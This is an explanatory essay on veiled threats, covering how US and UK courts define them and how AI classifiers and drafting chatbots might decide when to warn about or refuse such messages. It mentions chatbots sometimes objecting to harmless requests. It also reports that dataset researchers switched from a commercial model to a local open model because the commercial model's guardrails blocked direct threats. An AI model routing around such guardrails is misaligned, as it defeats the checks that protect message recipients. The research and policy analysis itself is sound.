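# Veiled threats and AI systems: whether models can recognize them and which legal standard should decide a refusal

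## What a veiled threat is and what an AI system is asked to do with it

A veiled threat is a message that conveys an intention to harm someone without stating it. The usual example is "I know where you live." As the forensic phonetician Tompkinson explains in *Spoken Threats from Production to Perception*, nothing in the sentence expresses a plan to do anything unpleasant. Only the setting can make it a threat. A courier or an old neighbour can say it as a plain remark, while a man the listener fears can say it to mean that violence may follow.

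Social media companies use AI systems to sort posts that may contain veiled threats. People who have received a disturbing text ask a chatbot how to interpret it, and other people ask a chatbot to write such a text for them. A chatbot that declines to write it is applying some test of what counts as a threat, even if the test is unwritten. Courts have argued for decades over what the test should be for a human speaker. It is less clear how far their answers apply to software that drafts text. That depends partly on whether the software can recognize a veiled threat.

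### Direct, conditional and veiled threats

A veiled threat leaves the target to infer the harm, whereas a direct threat states the harm the speaker will do, as in "I'm going to kill you." Almost any ordinary sentence can be a veiled threat. Researchers at the University of York list statements of fact, questions, warnings and even compliments among the possible forms, and give the example "Do you like hospital food?" Linguists usually call these messages indirect threats, while people who build datasets for testing AI models tend to call them implicit threats.

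A conditional threat makes the harm depend on whether the target complies, and it can be direct or veiled. "Pay me or I'll break your legs" is conditional and direct, while "Pay me. I know where you live" is conditional and veiled. Most threats don't make a demand. Christensen (2019), in *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*, cites a count of 470 written threats from US cases, of which only about a quarter were conditional. According to Christensen, all threats are meant to intimidate, and some senders want nothing else from the target.

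Veiled wording gives the sender deniability, which is the ability to claim an innocent meaning that the words allow. A defendant can tell a court that he was only passing on a friendly warning, and that claim will be consistent with the wording. Deniability comes in degrees. Tompkinson compares "I know where you live" with a message that warns of a bomb and gives a time and a place. The sender of the bomb message can also claim to have been helping, but the listener has much less to infer.

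### Warnings, insults and lawful ultimatums

Even legal experts have trouble distinguishing threats from predictions, promises, warnings and insults, according to *In the wake of hate*, a study of anonymous threats sent during the 2016 US presidential election. Some working distinctions exist, however.

Warnings and threats both predict something bad, but according to Christensen, someone who gives a warning has no control over the outcome and does not want it to happen. "Watch out, the ice is thin" is a warning. Christensen contrasts this kind of message with an email whose sender complained about how the recipients treated dissent, then wrote "WATCH OUT all of you will reap what you sow". The complaint serves to justify whatever the recipients are told to watch out for, whereas someone giving an honest warning has no reason to justify the harm.

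An insult expresses contempt without announcing any harm to come. In *ThreatCore*, a dataset for testing threat detection, Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi (2026) label a message a threat only if it conveys an intent to harm, however vulgar or violent its language. They re-examined 4,088 tweets that an earlier dataset had labeled as targeted insults, a category that was supposed to include threats, and found 21 threats. A system that reacts to hostile vocabulary will therefore flag many people who are merely rude, and it may miss a politely worded threat.

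Ultimatums are harder because they have the same form as conditional threats. Someone who writes "Pay or I will sue" is using an unwelcome consequence to pressure the reader. So is a mother who says she will take away a toy unless her child puts his shoes on, one of Tompkinson's examples of lawful everyday threats. The difference lies in what the speaker proposes to do, since a creditor is entitled to sue but not to break anyone's legs.

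Legal systems draw this boundary in different places. In the United States, the constitutional category of "true threats" covers only threats of violence, so a threat to sue falls outside it. In the UK, section 181 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm. Serious harm includes serious financial loss, so a threat of a large enough lawsuit could qualify. The Act therefore provides a defence for threats of financial loss if the threat reinforced a reasonable demand and the sender reasonably believed it was a proper means of doing so. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

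The defence does not cover threats of injury, even when the creditor is owed the money. A lawful ultimatum can also contain a veiled threat, as when a letter demanding payment goes on to mention the debtor's route to work.

### True threats and the sender's state of mind

In US constitutional law, a true threat is a communication that seriously conveys that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Free-speech law does not protect it. The word "true" excludes jokes and exaggeration, such as "I am going to kill you for showing up late." That example comes from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had sent hundreds of messages to a singer he had never met. Under that decision, whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient. The sender's state of mind matters only later, when a court decides whether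 it may punish him.

That step concerns the mental element of a crime (*mens rea*), the state of mind that the offence requires. Someone who takes another person's coat is not a thief if he honestly believes it is his own. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, grades these states of mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The sender of a message acts with purpose if he wants his words to be taken as a threat, and with knowledge if he is practically certain that they will be. He is reckless if he realizes that others could take the words as threatening violence and sends them anyway. He is negligent if he never noticed a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

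Suppose a man sends "I know where you live" to a former partner who has stopped answering him. Under the objective standard, the question is whether a reasonable person who knew the context would take the message as a threat of violence. Under the recklessness standard, it is whether he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take it that way. Under the intent standard, it is whether he meant it as a threat.

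His explanation may decide the case under one standard and be irrelevant under another. Suppose he wanted to drop off a box of her things and never realized how the words would sound. He may still be liable under the objective standard, but not under the recklessness or intent standards. If he did realize how they would sound and used them anyway, he escapes liability only under the intent standard. *Counterman* made recklessness the minimum for criminal punishment in the United States, and the UK offence in section 181 requires either intent or recklessness.

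### What the system can see

An AI system may have to classify a message that someone has already sent, advise a person who received one, or draft one for a sender. The system has quite different evidence in each case.

A classifier receives the words and whatever context the platform attaches to them, which can be very little. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online discussions about technology-facilitated abuse, ran 10,845 Reddit comments through Perspective, an automated scorer of abusive language. The tool scored each comment on its own, after the researchers had removed links, hashtags and emojis. Such scores can signal harmful language but, according to the study, they do not settle what the writer intended.

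*Violence and incitement*, Meta's policy for platforms such as Facebook, partly makes up for this by requiring context before moderators remove a veiled threat. They need both a threat signal, such as implied knowledge of someone's home address, and a contextual signal, such as a report from the target or confirmation from local experts that violence could be imminent. Under this rule, a post telling an adult "I know where you live" would normally stay up until the target complained or someone with local knowledge warned of violence. Meta can wait for a complaint because the message has already been posted, but a tool that is still drafting the message can get context only from the sender.

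A person who asks for advice brings context that a classifier lacks. One of the messages in *Counterman* read "Was that you in the white Jeep?", which on its own is a question about a car. The woman who received it knew that it came from a stranger she had repeatedly blocked, and she could have told a chatbot this. The chatbot would have heard only her side, with no way to check it or to know what the sender was thinking. These limits matter less for advice, because suggesting that she keep the messages, tell someone and consider going to the police does not depend on proving what the sender meant.

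Drafting is unusual because the system sees the request itself, which moderators and courts rarely do, and people sometimes state their purpose in it. A user who asks for a note that will frighten a neighbour but won't hold up in court has supplied direct evidence of intent. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Counterman* that prosecutors usually have no such evidence. A user can also lie or omit relevant facts, such as a restraining order. Someone who says the line is for a crime novel may well be telling the truth, but the system cannot check, and it cannot see whether anyone will send the text or to whom.

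The recipient's reaction is also missing while a message is being drafted. Storey (1995), in *The language of threats*, concluded that whether a message is a threat usually depends on factors such as the speaker's intent, the hearer's understanding and the context, and that it may be impossible to construct a definition that ignores context. A drafting tool has to predict how the recipient will read the words, using only the user's description of that person.

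### Recognizing a threat and refusing to write one

An AI system can recognize a veiled threat and still have good reason to help. The request may come from someone who received the threat and wants it explained, or from a novelist who wants a convincing villain. Bruni and colleagues had Grok-3, a commercial model, write about 4,000 veiled threats for a dataset. They switched to a small open model on their own machines for 2,000 direct threats, because content guardrails were particularly restrictive for those. Their purpose was the same in both cases. The difference seems to have been how openly the text stated the harm, which is a poor guide to whether anyone will get hurt.

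A system can also decline to write a message as requested without concluding that it is a threat. It can ask who the message is for, or offer a version that makes the same complaint without the ominous line. Recognizing a threat requires judging what the words convey, while deciding whether to refuse also requires considering how uncertain that judgment is and the consequences of a mistake. Two systems that interpret a message the same way could therefore reasonably treat the request differently.

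An AI tool need not use the same test for declining to help that a court uses for punishing a speaker. A conviction under section 181 can bring up to five years in prison. The Supreme Court required a mental element in *Counterman* largely because people who fear a mistaken prosecution, or just the legal bills, will hold back lawful speech. A chatbot's refusal carries no criminal penalty, and the user can still write the message himself. That weakens the case for requiring a tool to find intent before it declines, but doesn't eliminate it, because a tool that many people rely on for complaints and demand letters can also discourage lawful speech, and users get no hearing when it refuses.

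British regulation already allows online services to remove content that a court might not punish. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tells services in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) to treat content as illegal when there are "reasonable grounds to infer" an offence, a lower threshold than criminal proof. Services may also prohibit more than the law does, although Ofcom encourages them to consider the effect on users' freedom of expression.

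All three court standards also fit a drafting tool poorly because they apply to the person who sends the message, while the tool is in the position of someone helping that person. Criminal law has separate rules for helpers, which Ofcom illustrates with a getaway driver, who assists in a robbery without carrying it out. The intent and recklessness standards depend on the speaker's state of mind, which a drafting tool applying either standard would have to judge from whatever that person chose to type.

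## The case for judging by how a reasonable reader would take the message

Under the objective standard, a court or a drafting tool does not have to work out what the sender was thinking. Supporters consider it the right test, as well as the easier one to apply, because a threat causes harm when someone reads it.

### Fear does not depend on intent

The singer in *Counterman*, whom the courts call C.W., received some messages that looked ordinary, such as "Good morning sweetheart" and an offer to pick something up for her at the store. But they came from a stranger she kept blocking, who also told her to die. She canceled shows, stopped going anywhere alone and lost income. At sentencing, the defense argued that the sender believed he and C.W. were in conversation. If so, he may not have known he was threatening anyone, but she would have been just as afraid.

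Defending the conviction, the Colorado Attorney General's Office argued in its *Brief on the Merits for Respondent* (2023) that threats make people fear for their safety and rearrange their lives, whatever the sender had in mind. Threats also silence people, since answering a stalker may provoke him or help him find his target. The brief cites federal estimates that in 2019 about 300,000 people whose stalkers used technology feared death or injury, and about 900,000 took precautions such as changing their locks or daily routine. The figures show how much harm the fear does, but not how often senders cause that fear by accident, the situation in which the objective standard gives a different result from the other two.

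Veiled wording strengthens the argument, because a sender may choose it for its deniability. A test that requires proof of intent therefore gives careful senders the most protection. Bloomberg Law's *The Supreme Court Should Move to Protect Victims of True Threats*, an opinion piece, warned that a "devious" stalker could escape prosecution by mixing delusional-sounding messages in with his threats. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly argued in her *Counterman* dissent that a delusional speaker may not realize he is threatening anyone, a devious one can deny realizing it, and a lucky one may leave no evidence either way. An objective test covers all of these speakers, but it also covers someone who merely chose his words badly.

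A jury can test an innocent explanation by hearing witnesses and seeing how the sender and recipient dealt with each other over months, but an AI tool cannot. Under the objective standard, the explanation matters only if it changes how the recipient would read the message. A user who writes "it's for my brother, we joke like this all the time" is describing the recipient, while one who writes "I don't mean anything by it" is describing only their own intent.

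### Barrett's dissent and Colorado's history

Barrett lost seven to two, with only Justice Clarence Thomas joining her. She began with the reason the First Amendment leaves threats unprotected, which is to spare people the fear of violence and the disruption that comes with it. She thought an objective test "complements" that explanation, according to The Federal Docket, a legal news site. She then pointed out that the law can restrict obscenity, misleading advertising, "fighting words" (insults likely to start a fight) and defamation of private individuals regardless of what the speaker had in mind. She saw no reason to give threats more protection.

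Incitement to violence is an awkward exception, because the government has to prove that the speaker intended it. Barrett answered, as Law&Crime quotes her, that incitement is a form of advocacy and often arises in politics, where an intent requirement helps separate it from protected rhetoric. She rejected the majority's comparison with defamation of public figures, which requires recklessness. She dismissed recklessness as a "Goldilocks judgment", in a line reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog.

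The majority answered her in footnotes, saying that the U.S. Supreme Court had not upheld a fighting-words conviction in 80 years, that it had already rejected her reading of the obscenity cases, and that fear of punishment deters advertisers less than it deters most speakers. These replies weaken her analogies but do not address her argument about the purpose of the rule.

The two sides also disagreed about the history. Colorado cited a 1776 English trial in which the judge told jurors to convict if the letter conveyed a threat to kill and the prisoner knew its contents. A New Jersey law of 1795 made it a crime to "knowingly" send a threatening letter, and required intent only for letters meant to extort. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose separate opinion FindLaw reprints, thought the old statutes and cases reflected a common-sense view that threatening someone is an intentional act. Barrett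 counted the lack of early evidence on the question against Counterman, because he was the one asking for an extra requirement. That is a fair way to settle a close constitutional question, but it gives a chatbot designer little guidance.

Even Colorado's version contains a small mental element, because the sender has to know what the message says. The Court gave the example of someone who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing it contains a threatening letter. Everyone in the case agreed that this person is not liable.

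### Whose reading counts

Courts that use the objective standard disagree about who the reasonable person is. Some ask whether a reasonable person in the recipient's place, knowing what the recipient knew, would take the message as a threat. Others ask whether a reasonable person in the sender's place would foresee that reaction. A third approach is to ask how a neutral bystander who knows the whole context would take the message.

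The same message can be a threat under one version of this standard and harmless under another. Suppose a new neighbor texts a woman, "Saw you got home late last night." He is trying to be friendly and doesn't know that a former boyfriend has been following her. She doesn't recognize the number. A reasonable recipient in her position could well take the text as a threat, but a reasonable sender who knew nothing of the former boyfriend would not expect her to. An informed bystander would know both sides and see the text as a neighbor's clumsy attempt to be friendly.

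The reverse can also happen. A man tells his friends that he is going to hurt his business partner, then writes to the partner, "See you at the warehouse on Friday." The partner is expecting to collect some keys and sees nothing unusual in the message. Those words would not alarm a reasonable recipient, and a reasonable sender would not expect them to. But the informed bystander, who has heard what the man told his friends, might find them chilling.

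Colorado's lawyers conceded that a "reasonable speaker" or "reasonable listener" test cannot, on its own, separate threats from protected speech. The state's test is whether an intended or foreseeable recipient would reasonably perceive a serious intent to commit violence. The factors to consider are the broader exchange, the relationship between the two people, how the message arrived and how the intended recipient reacted.

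The sender's version is the most workable for a tool that drafts messages. The tool interacts with the sender, so it can assess whether someone who knew what this user knows would expect the message to frighten the recipient. It usually cannot discover a fact like the former boyfriend. This version also lets the tool warn the user that a line may sound menacing without accusing him of intending it.

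### Posters that threatened by their history

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used the sender's version of the test in *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002). An anti-abortion group had published posters that looked like old "wanted" notices, labeling doctors who performed abortions "GUILTY" and giving personal details such as home addresses. The group also helped compile files on abortion providers, which later appeared on a website that struck through the names of those who had been murdered. The posters contained no statement that anyone would hurt the doctors.

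The doctors had reason to take the posters as threats. In 1993 and 1994, gunmen killed three doctors after similar posters about them had circulated. By 1995, when the group issued its first poster, such posters had come to imply a threat that their text did not state. Doctors the group named wore bulletproof vests. The court asked whether a reasonable person would foresee that the doctors would take the posters as a serious expression of intent to harm them. It held, by six votes to five, that the posters were true threats. It upheld the jury's finding of liability but sent back for review the punitive damages, which made up most of an award of more than $100 million.

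Colorado supported its position with an 1896 case in which a Texas court overturned a conviction for a letter that promised "woe be unto you and yours" if the recipient disobeyed. The judges consulted a dictionary and the Bible and found no definite threat of violence. Their test was also objective, since they never asked what the writer had intended, but they considered only the meaning of the phrase. An objective standard applied that way misses most veiled threats. An AI classifier that scores a message without its history has the same weakness.

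Judge Alex Kozinski, one of the dissenters in the Ninth Circuit, argued that a threat has to convey that the speaker or his associates will do the harm, and that the evidence did not show this group was behind the earlier killings. His objection is serious, because a newspaper that printed the same names and addresses might also have frightened the doctors. The majority's answer depended partly on the group's awareness of the killings and of the fear that the posters caused. The main statute in the case also required an intent to intimidate. The posters are therefore good evidence that context can turn innocuous text into a threat, but weaker evidence that a court should ignore what the sender knew or intended.

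### Seashells reading "86 47"

A federal prosecution in North Carolina now raises the question of whether context can make four digits a threat. In May 2025 James Comey, a former director of the FBI, posted a photograph on Instagram of shells that spelled out "86 47". He captioned it "Cool shell formation on my beach walk", according to *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* (Roberts, 2026). "86" is old slang for getting rid of something, and Donald Trump is the 47th president. After an 11-month investigation, a grand jury indicted Comey on April 28, 2026 on two felony charges: threatening the president and transmitting a threat across state lines.

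The government's case relies on an objective standard. According to AP's *Former FBI Director explains "86 47" seashells post* (2026), the indictment depends on how a "reasonable recipient who is familiar with the circumstances" would interpret the post. Trump has said that even a child would know it meant assassination. Comey's lawyers use the same standard to argue the opposite. They say that people have long used "86" to mean "eject", that thousands of items on sale online carry the slogan, and that protesters regularly display it. They add that even a reader who saw a hint of violence in it would take it as political exaggeration.

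Comey soon deleted the post and wrote that he hadn't realized some people associated the numbers with violence. That statement would be irrelevant under a purely objective standard, but it matters in this prosecution because of *Counterman* and because the indictment accuses him of acting "knowingly and willfully". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, has said that prosecutors will prove intent with witnesses and documents.

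On the objective question alone, the post looks much less like a threat than the abortion posters. The posters named private individuals, told readers where to find them, and followed a series of killings linked to the same format. Prosecutors can fairly point out that a gunman wounded Trump in 2024, which a reasonable reader would know. But that attack did not change the slogan's meaning the way the murders changed the meaning of a "wanted" poster. Trump's own reaction carries some weight under Colorado's list of factors, although he had publicly called for Comey's prosecution and was hardly a neutral reader.

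Techdirt, a site scornful of the Comey prosecution, reported in August 2026 that the government had turned to AI prompts, a former Mafia hitman and Comey's own novel for help in reading "86" as a threat. A chatbot can probably confirm that some people have used the number to mean "kill", but that doesn't show that a reasonable person would have understood it that way under a holiday photograph. A tool that flags messages only because a term in them can mean "kill" will mistake a lot of slang for threats.

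No court has yet ruled on whether the post is a true threat. On September 25, 2026, Judge Louise Flanagan moved the arraignment to January 2027, with a trial date to be set if Comey pleads not guilty, according to Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026). She called four defense motions, including the one disputing that the post is a true threat, "ripe for decision". They were still pending in late October, when Roberts thought the case might well go to trial.

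### Reasonable to whom?

Comey can afford good lawyers to explain his slang, but Sotomayor was concerned about speakers who are easier to misread. She wrote that jurors decide where angry exaggeration ends by relying on language norms that differ between communities, and that members of religious and cultural minorities may use expressions that outsiders misunderstand. She added that racial stereotypes can also affect the result, citing research on how people perceive rap lyrics. Popehat's *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, from a blog on free-speech law, argues more broadly that a country as diverse as the United States has no uniform "reasonable person". If that is right, applying the objective standard in practice means judging a message by how the majority would feel about it.

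Defenders of the standard reply that the test can take context into account. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man at a rally said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court found no true threat, and Colorado's lawyers stressed that the Court relied on the conditional wording, the political setting and his listeners' laughter. Likewise, a violent lyric means something different when a rapper performs it for fans than when he texts it to his former girlfriend.

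This reply works when the person judging has the context and believes it. A juror who hears that a phrase is a standing joke in an online group must still decide whether to believe that, and may fall back on his own sense of how decent people talk. A language model may recognize more dialects and in-jokes than any one juror, but it learned what sounds threatening from its training data and from the people who rated its answers, who may have had little in common with the recipient. Asking about a particular reader helps, because "How would her cousin take this, given how the family talks?" leaves less room for majority taste than "Is this threatening?"

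### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, made another argument for objective standards, one specific to AI, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many laws impose liability only on someone who had a particular state of mind, and current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do. A company could therefore escape liability by giving a program a job that an employee used to do.

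Ayres and Balkin propose closing this gap with existing legal tools. Courts can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can require reasonable care and ignore intention. The people and companies that design and use the program are responsible for it, and replacing a human agent with software should not reduce their duty of care. A company whose chatbot wrote threats could not defend itself by saying the chatbot meant nothing by them.

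*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability rules covering AI agents, warns that most judges and juries lack the machine learning expertise to decide whether a system's outputs are reasonable. It proposes judging developers by whether they build in safeguards, such as checks before an agent acts. Expertise is less of a problem for threats, because jurors can read a message and decide how it would strike someone. They would still need expert help to decide whether a better filter could have caught it.

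The argument is less useful when a person asks a chatbot to draft a message, because that person does have intentions. Ayres and Balkin offer a way to judge the company's conduct but leave open how the chatbot should judge its user's request. Reasonable care may even require attention to the user's intent. A careful human ghostwriter would ask who a letter was for, and would stop work if the client said he wanted to scare his ex-wife, even if the wording was mild. If using software should not reduce a company's duty, its chatbot should stop in that case too. An objective standard for the company is therefore compatible with any of the three standards for the message.

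Their argument is strongest when nobody reads the message before it goes out. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to get a late tenant to pay, and the agent writes and sends a text that mentions the tenant's children and their school. The landlord never saw the text, so he is in much the same position as the person delivering the sealed envelope. The agent didn't intend a threat, at least in any sense a criminal court would recognize. The tenant is still frightened, and only an objective standard, applied to whoever built or deployed the agent, gives the tenant anyone to hold responsible.

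## The case for asking whether the sender ignored a known risk

The recklessness standard keeps the objective question and adds the question of whether the sender realized that others might take the message as a threat and sent it anyway. The reasons for adding this question come mainly from *Counterman*.

### The messages to C.W.

Billy Counterman wrote to C.W. on Facebook from 2014 to 2016, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Amid small talk, he mentioned "physical sightings" of her and "a fine display with your partner", suggesting that he was watching her. Even some of the alarming messages were hard to interpret. In one, according to The Washington Times (2023), he wrote "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" and then invited her out for coffee. At the Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts questioned how some of the statements could count as threats.

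Colorado charged Counterman with stalking, under a law against repeated communications that cause serious emotional distress and would cause it in a reasonable person. Prosecutors planned to offer only his messages as evidence. The trial judge applied the objective standard and ruled that the messages were true threats, and a jury then convicted him. He was sentenced to four and a half years, according to Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*.

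Seven justices voted in June 2023 to throw out Counterman's conviction. Five of them, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, made recklessness the standard for threat prosecutions generally, while Justices Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch would have approved it only for stalking cases like this one. Neither Colorado nor Counterman had argued for recklessness. Sotomayor pointed out in her opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, that the idea came mainly from a few pages at the end of a brief by the federal government. Colorado could still try to convict Counterman under the new standard.

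### Speech that people hold back

Kagan was concerned about people who have threatened nobody, though she did not dispute that the messages frightened C.W. or that states may punish true threats. Such people may leave out something they have every right to say because they fear a mistaken prosecution or a legal bill, or because they don't know whether the law would treat it as a threat. A tenant who wants to write "You'll regret this" to his landlord, meaning that he will call the housing inspector, might decide not to complain at all.

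Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The U.S. Supreme Court tries to reduce it by making prosecutors prove something about the speaker's state of mind, which gives honest speakers a margin for error. The Court acknowledged that some people who made real threats will go free because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. It had accepted a similar tradeoff in libel law, for statements about public figures, more than half a century earlier.

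The ACLU, a civil liberties group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. Its lawyer Brian Hauss argued that people would stop speaking altogether if they could go to jail for failing to predict how others would take their words.

Norton (2025) objects that the Court considered only how fear of punishment silences speakers, when fear of threats and stalking silences targets at least as directly and as often. Both effects are hard to measure, and the majority relied on precedent, not data, to show that an objective test deters lawful speech. Counterman's case illustrates this deterrence poorly, because it is hard to see what worthwhile speech would be lost if men had to stop writing to strangers who keep blocking them. The majority's argument is more convincing for a single sentence in an angry complaint, which is closer to what people ask a chatbot to draft.

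The same argument could support a requirement to prove intent. The majority stopped at recklessness because it expected each stricter standard to protect less additional lawful speech while making threats harder to prosecute. It also thought reckless senders deserve punishment because they knowingly expose others to serious harm. It declined to borrow the intent rule for incitement because most speech that resembles a threat is further from political protest than speech that resembles incitement.

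Critics expected *Counterman* to help stalkers who were delusional or claimed to be. Birnholtz and Kugler (2026), in *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, studied what courts had done and found that this had largely not happened. No federal conviction had been overturned because of *Counterman*, and some courts had even cited it as a reason to admit damaging evidence about a defendant's intent. Some state courts did vacate convictions because of faulty jury instructions. Birnholtz and Kugler warn that this could change, partly because states disagree about whether the standard applies to civil cases such as protective orders. Counting overturned convictions also misses any cases that prosecutors decided not to bring.

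### What recklessness requires

In the full legal formula, the risk that the sender consciously disregards has to be unjustifiable as well as substantial.

Suppose a plumber wants to text "I'm coming to your house tonight" to a customer who owes him money. There is almost no risk that she will feel threatened if she has agreed to hand him a check that evening, but the risk is substantial if they were shouting at each other on the phone an hour ago. Courts don't define "substantial" as a percentage, and a risk can be substantial even if the harm probably won't happen.

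The plumber also has to be aware of the risk when he sends the text. If he is thinking only about his money and never considers that she could be frightened, he is at most negligent. Learning later that she called the police doesn't change what he knew at the time, but it would matter a great deal if he then sent a similar text. Courts usually have to infer awareness from what the sender had seen, such as the recipient's earlier replies or a friend's advice not to send the message.

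Finally, he has to send the text despite noticing how it might sound. He is then reckless even if he hopes she won't be scared. If he instead tells her that she can mail the check, he has dealt with the risk. Knowledge would require him to be practically certain that she would take the text as a threat.

Because the risk must be "unjustifiable," the standard excludes senders who had a good reason to take it. A woman using a borrowed phone might text a friend, "He knows where you live. Don't go home." She may realize that the friend could take this as a threat from a stranger, but the need to warn her friend justifies that risk.

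### Recklessness in British law

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, recklessness usually depends on whether the person saw the risk, as it does under *Counterman*. In Scotland it usually depends on whether a reasonable person would have seen it. A plumber who never thought about how his text would sound could therefore be reckless in Scotland, but not in the rest of the UK. The Scottish meaning is close to what American lawyers call negligence.

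Under section 181 of the Online Safety Act, prosecutors must prove that, when sending the message, the sender either intended someone who encountered it to fear that the threat would be carried out or was reckless about whether someone would. The section applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not in Scotland, so recklessness here requires that the sender was actually aware of the risk.

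That person does not have to be the target. A sender who knows that a woman's teenage son reads her messages may have to consider the son's reaction as well as hers. The risk also differs slightly from the one in the American test from *Counterman*, which is that people will see the message as threatening violence. Under section 181, the risk is that they will fear that the violence, or the other serious harm, will happen.

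### Ambiguous messages since 2023

In *United States v. Dennis* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered thousands of messages that a lawyer sent to former colleagues after his firm forced him out. He told one of them "u r going to get yours" and offered to water the plants at the man's home, with his sons' help, while he was out. He told another to "sleep with one eye open". The court upheld the convictions over both sets of messages because a message can imply violence as clearly as it can state it. Dennis argued on appeal that he mentioned mass shootings only to make his colleague take heed of such events. The judges answered that he could have offered that explanation to the jury.

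The Second Circuit overturned a third conviction, which involved texts to a colleague. The Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Second Circuit Uses Context to Draw Line on “True Threats” Evidence* explains that Dennis texted this colleague only during one evening and the next morning, when both were at a conference. Dennis wrote "I will find you," which sounds sinister by itself, just after asking the man to save him a seat at breakfast. The court concluded that Dennis was frustrated and, at most, wanted to embarrass his colleague professionally.

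The cyberstalking law in the case required intent to harass or intimidate, which is more than recklessness, but the decision still helps show how to tell what a sender knew. The firm's lawyers had sent Dennis a formal letter calling his messages "menacing" and "threatening", and the court noted that he kept writing. Someone who has read such a letter can argue that the lawyers were overreacting, but he can't easily claim it never occurred to him that his messages might seem threatening.

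In *United States v. Burger* (2026), the Fifth Circuit applied the recklessness standard. James Burger, an 18-year-old in Texas, used the gaming platform Roblox to visit a virtual church where players, often dressed as extremists, argued about religion and politics. According to the indictment, his character said that he had guns in case the authorities came for him, and later spoke of attacking Christians in April. His language was explicit, but the setting made it ambiguous because other players could not be sure whether he was acting a part.

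The trial judge dismissed the charges before trial. He saw no evidence that Burger had recklessly disregarded the risk that other players in a game would take his character seriously. The appeals court reversed the dismissal in March 2026, holding that whether Burger was reckless was a question for trial. Two players had been worried enough to report the statements to the FBI, and the court wanted their testimony heard.

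The other players' reactions are better evidence of how a reasonable player would take the statements than of what Burger realized. A jury might learn more about his state of mind from the search for nearby festivals that investigators found on his devices. No other player could see that search, so it didn't affect how the statements came across, but it could undercut a claim that he was only playing a role. A chatbot that is told "it's for a game" seldom has comparable evidence to check.

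### Whose awareness counts in drafting

A person who types something violent into a chatbot has not necessarily threatened anyone. In September 2026 a Florida woman allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot that she was about to shoot up the local sheriff's office. Anthropic's reviewers alerted the FBI, and the authorities arrested her. She has pleaded not guilty. In Reason's *Can a Chatbot Prompt Be a Punishable Threat?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that she committed the offense. Florida courts require purpose or knowledge, and even recklessness would require her to have realized that a person might read her words and feel threatened. Volokh thinks she probably assumed, as most users do, that only the software would see them.

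A drafting request is different because the user usually expects someone to read the result. One way to apply the recklessness standard is to ask whether the user is ignoring a risk, but the first request rarely provides much evidence either way. The plumber asks only for a text telling his customer that he is coming tonight. If the system helps everyone who seems unaware of the risk, it will write the text even when it has detected the risk itself, and the customer will be just as frightened as if the plumber had meant it as a threat.

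The alternative is to ask whether the system would be ignoring a risk. Software may not be aware of anything in the sense a criminal court means, but designers can build a rough equivalent. The system estimates how likely the recipient is to take the draft as a threat of violence and, if the chance is substantial, does not simply provide it.

This version catches the careless plumber's text, but a system that cannot recognize veiled threats never ignores a risk, because it never detects one. The company that built it therefore has little incentive to improve it. The Scottish meaning of recklessness avoids this problem because it would judge the system by what a competent system would have noticed.

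A designer can also combine the two versions by using the system's own estimate to decide when to raise the issue and the user's answer to decide what happens next.

### When the user insists

Suppose the plumber has mentioned the shouting match. The chatbot tells him that his customer could take "I'm coming to your house tonight" as a threat, and suggests asking her when he can collect the payment. He might reply that she has since apologized and invited him over. This is new information about the risk, and if it is plausible, the chatbot can write the text.

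If he replies "I don't care how she takes it", the system should stop, because his answer nearly fits the definition of recklessness. A reply of "Good, she should be scared" shows that he intends to scare her, so the system should refuse under any of the three standards.

The reply "Just write it the way I asked" is harder to judge. He has now read a warning, much as Dennis read the lawyers' letter, but he may not believe it. Chatbots sometimes object to harmless requests, and he may sincerely think this is one of those times. A criminal court might acquit him on that basis. The chatbot can ask why he expects her not to be alarmed. If he has no answer, it can decline to use that wording and still help him ask for his money.

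Warnings only work if they are fairly rare. If a system warns about every blunt message, users will get used to dismissing the warnings, and insisting on a message after a warning will be weak evidence that they recognized the risk. A warning can also help someone who wants to frighten the recipient less obviously, so the suggested alternative should remove any hint of harm instead of making it subtler. A determined user can also start a new conversation and leave out the shouting match, and then the system may have no reason to warn him.

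The plumber can also type the line into his phone himself. If he later tells a court that he never imagined it would frighten anyone, prosecutors could point to the chat log.

### If nobody is being punished

Courts use recklessness to separate people who deserve punishment from people who made a mistake. A refusal doesn't punish anyone, so it is not obvious why a chatbot's decision should depend on whether the user is blameworthy. A careless user who is refused loses a sentence and perhaps a minute, while the recipient of a message that gets written may be afraid to sleep at home. On this view, the objective standard is enough, and a chatbot should refuse to write anything that reads as a threat.

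The objection is right about why the Supreme Court chose recklessness, but what the user realizes also matters for reasons unrelated to blame. A warning may be enough for a user who hasn't noticed the problem, because he can then fix the message. If he already understands the risk and wants the wording anyway, a second warning will tell him nothing new. A system can therefore use the conscious-risk test to decide when to warn and when to stop helping, which it could not do by classifying the text alone.

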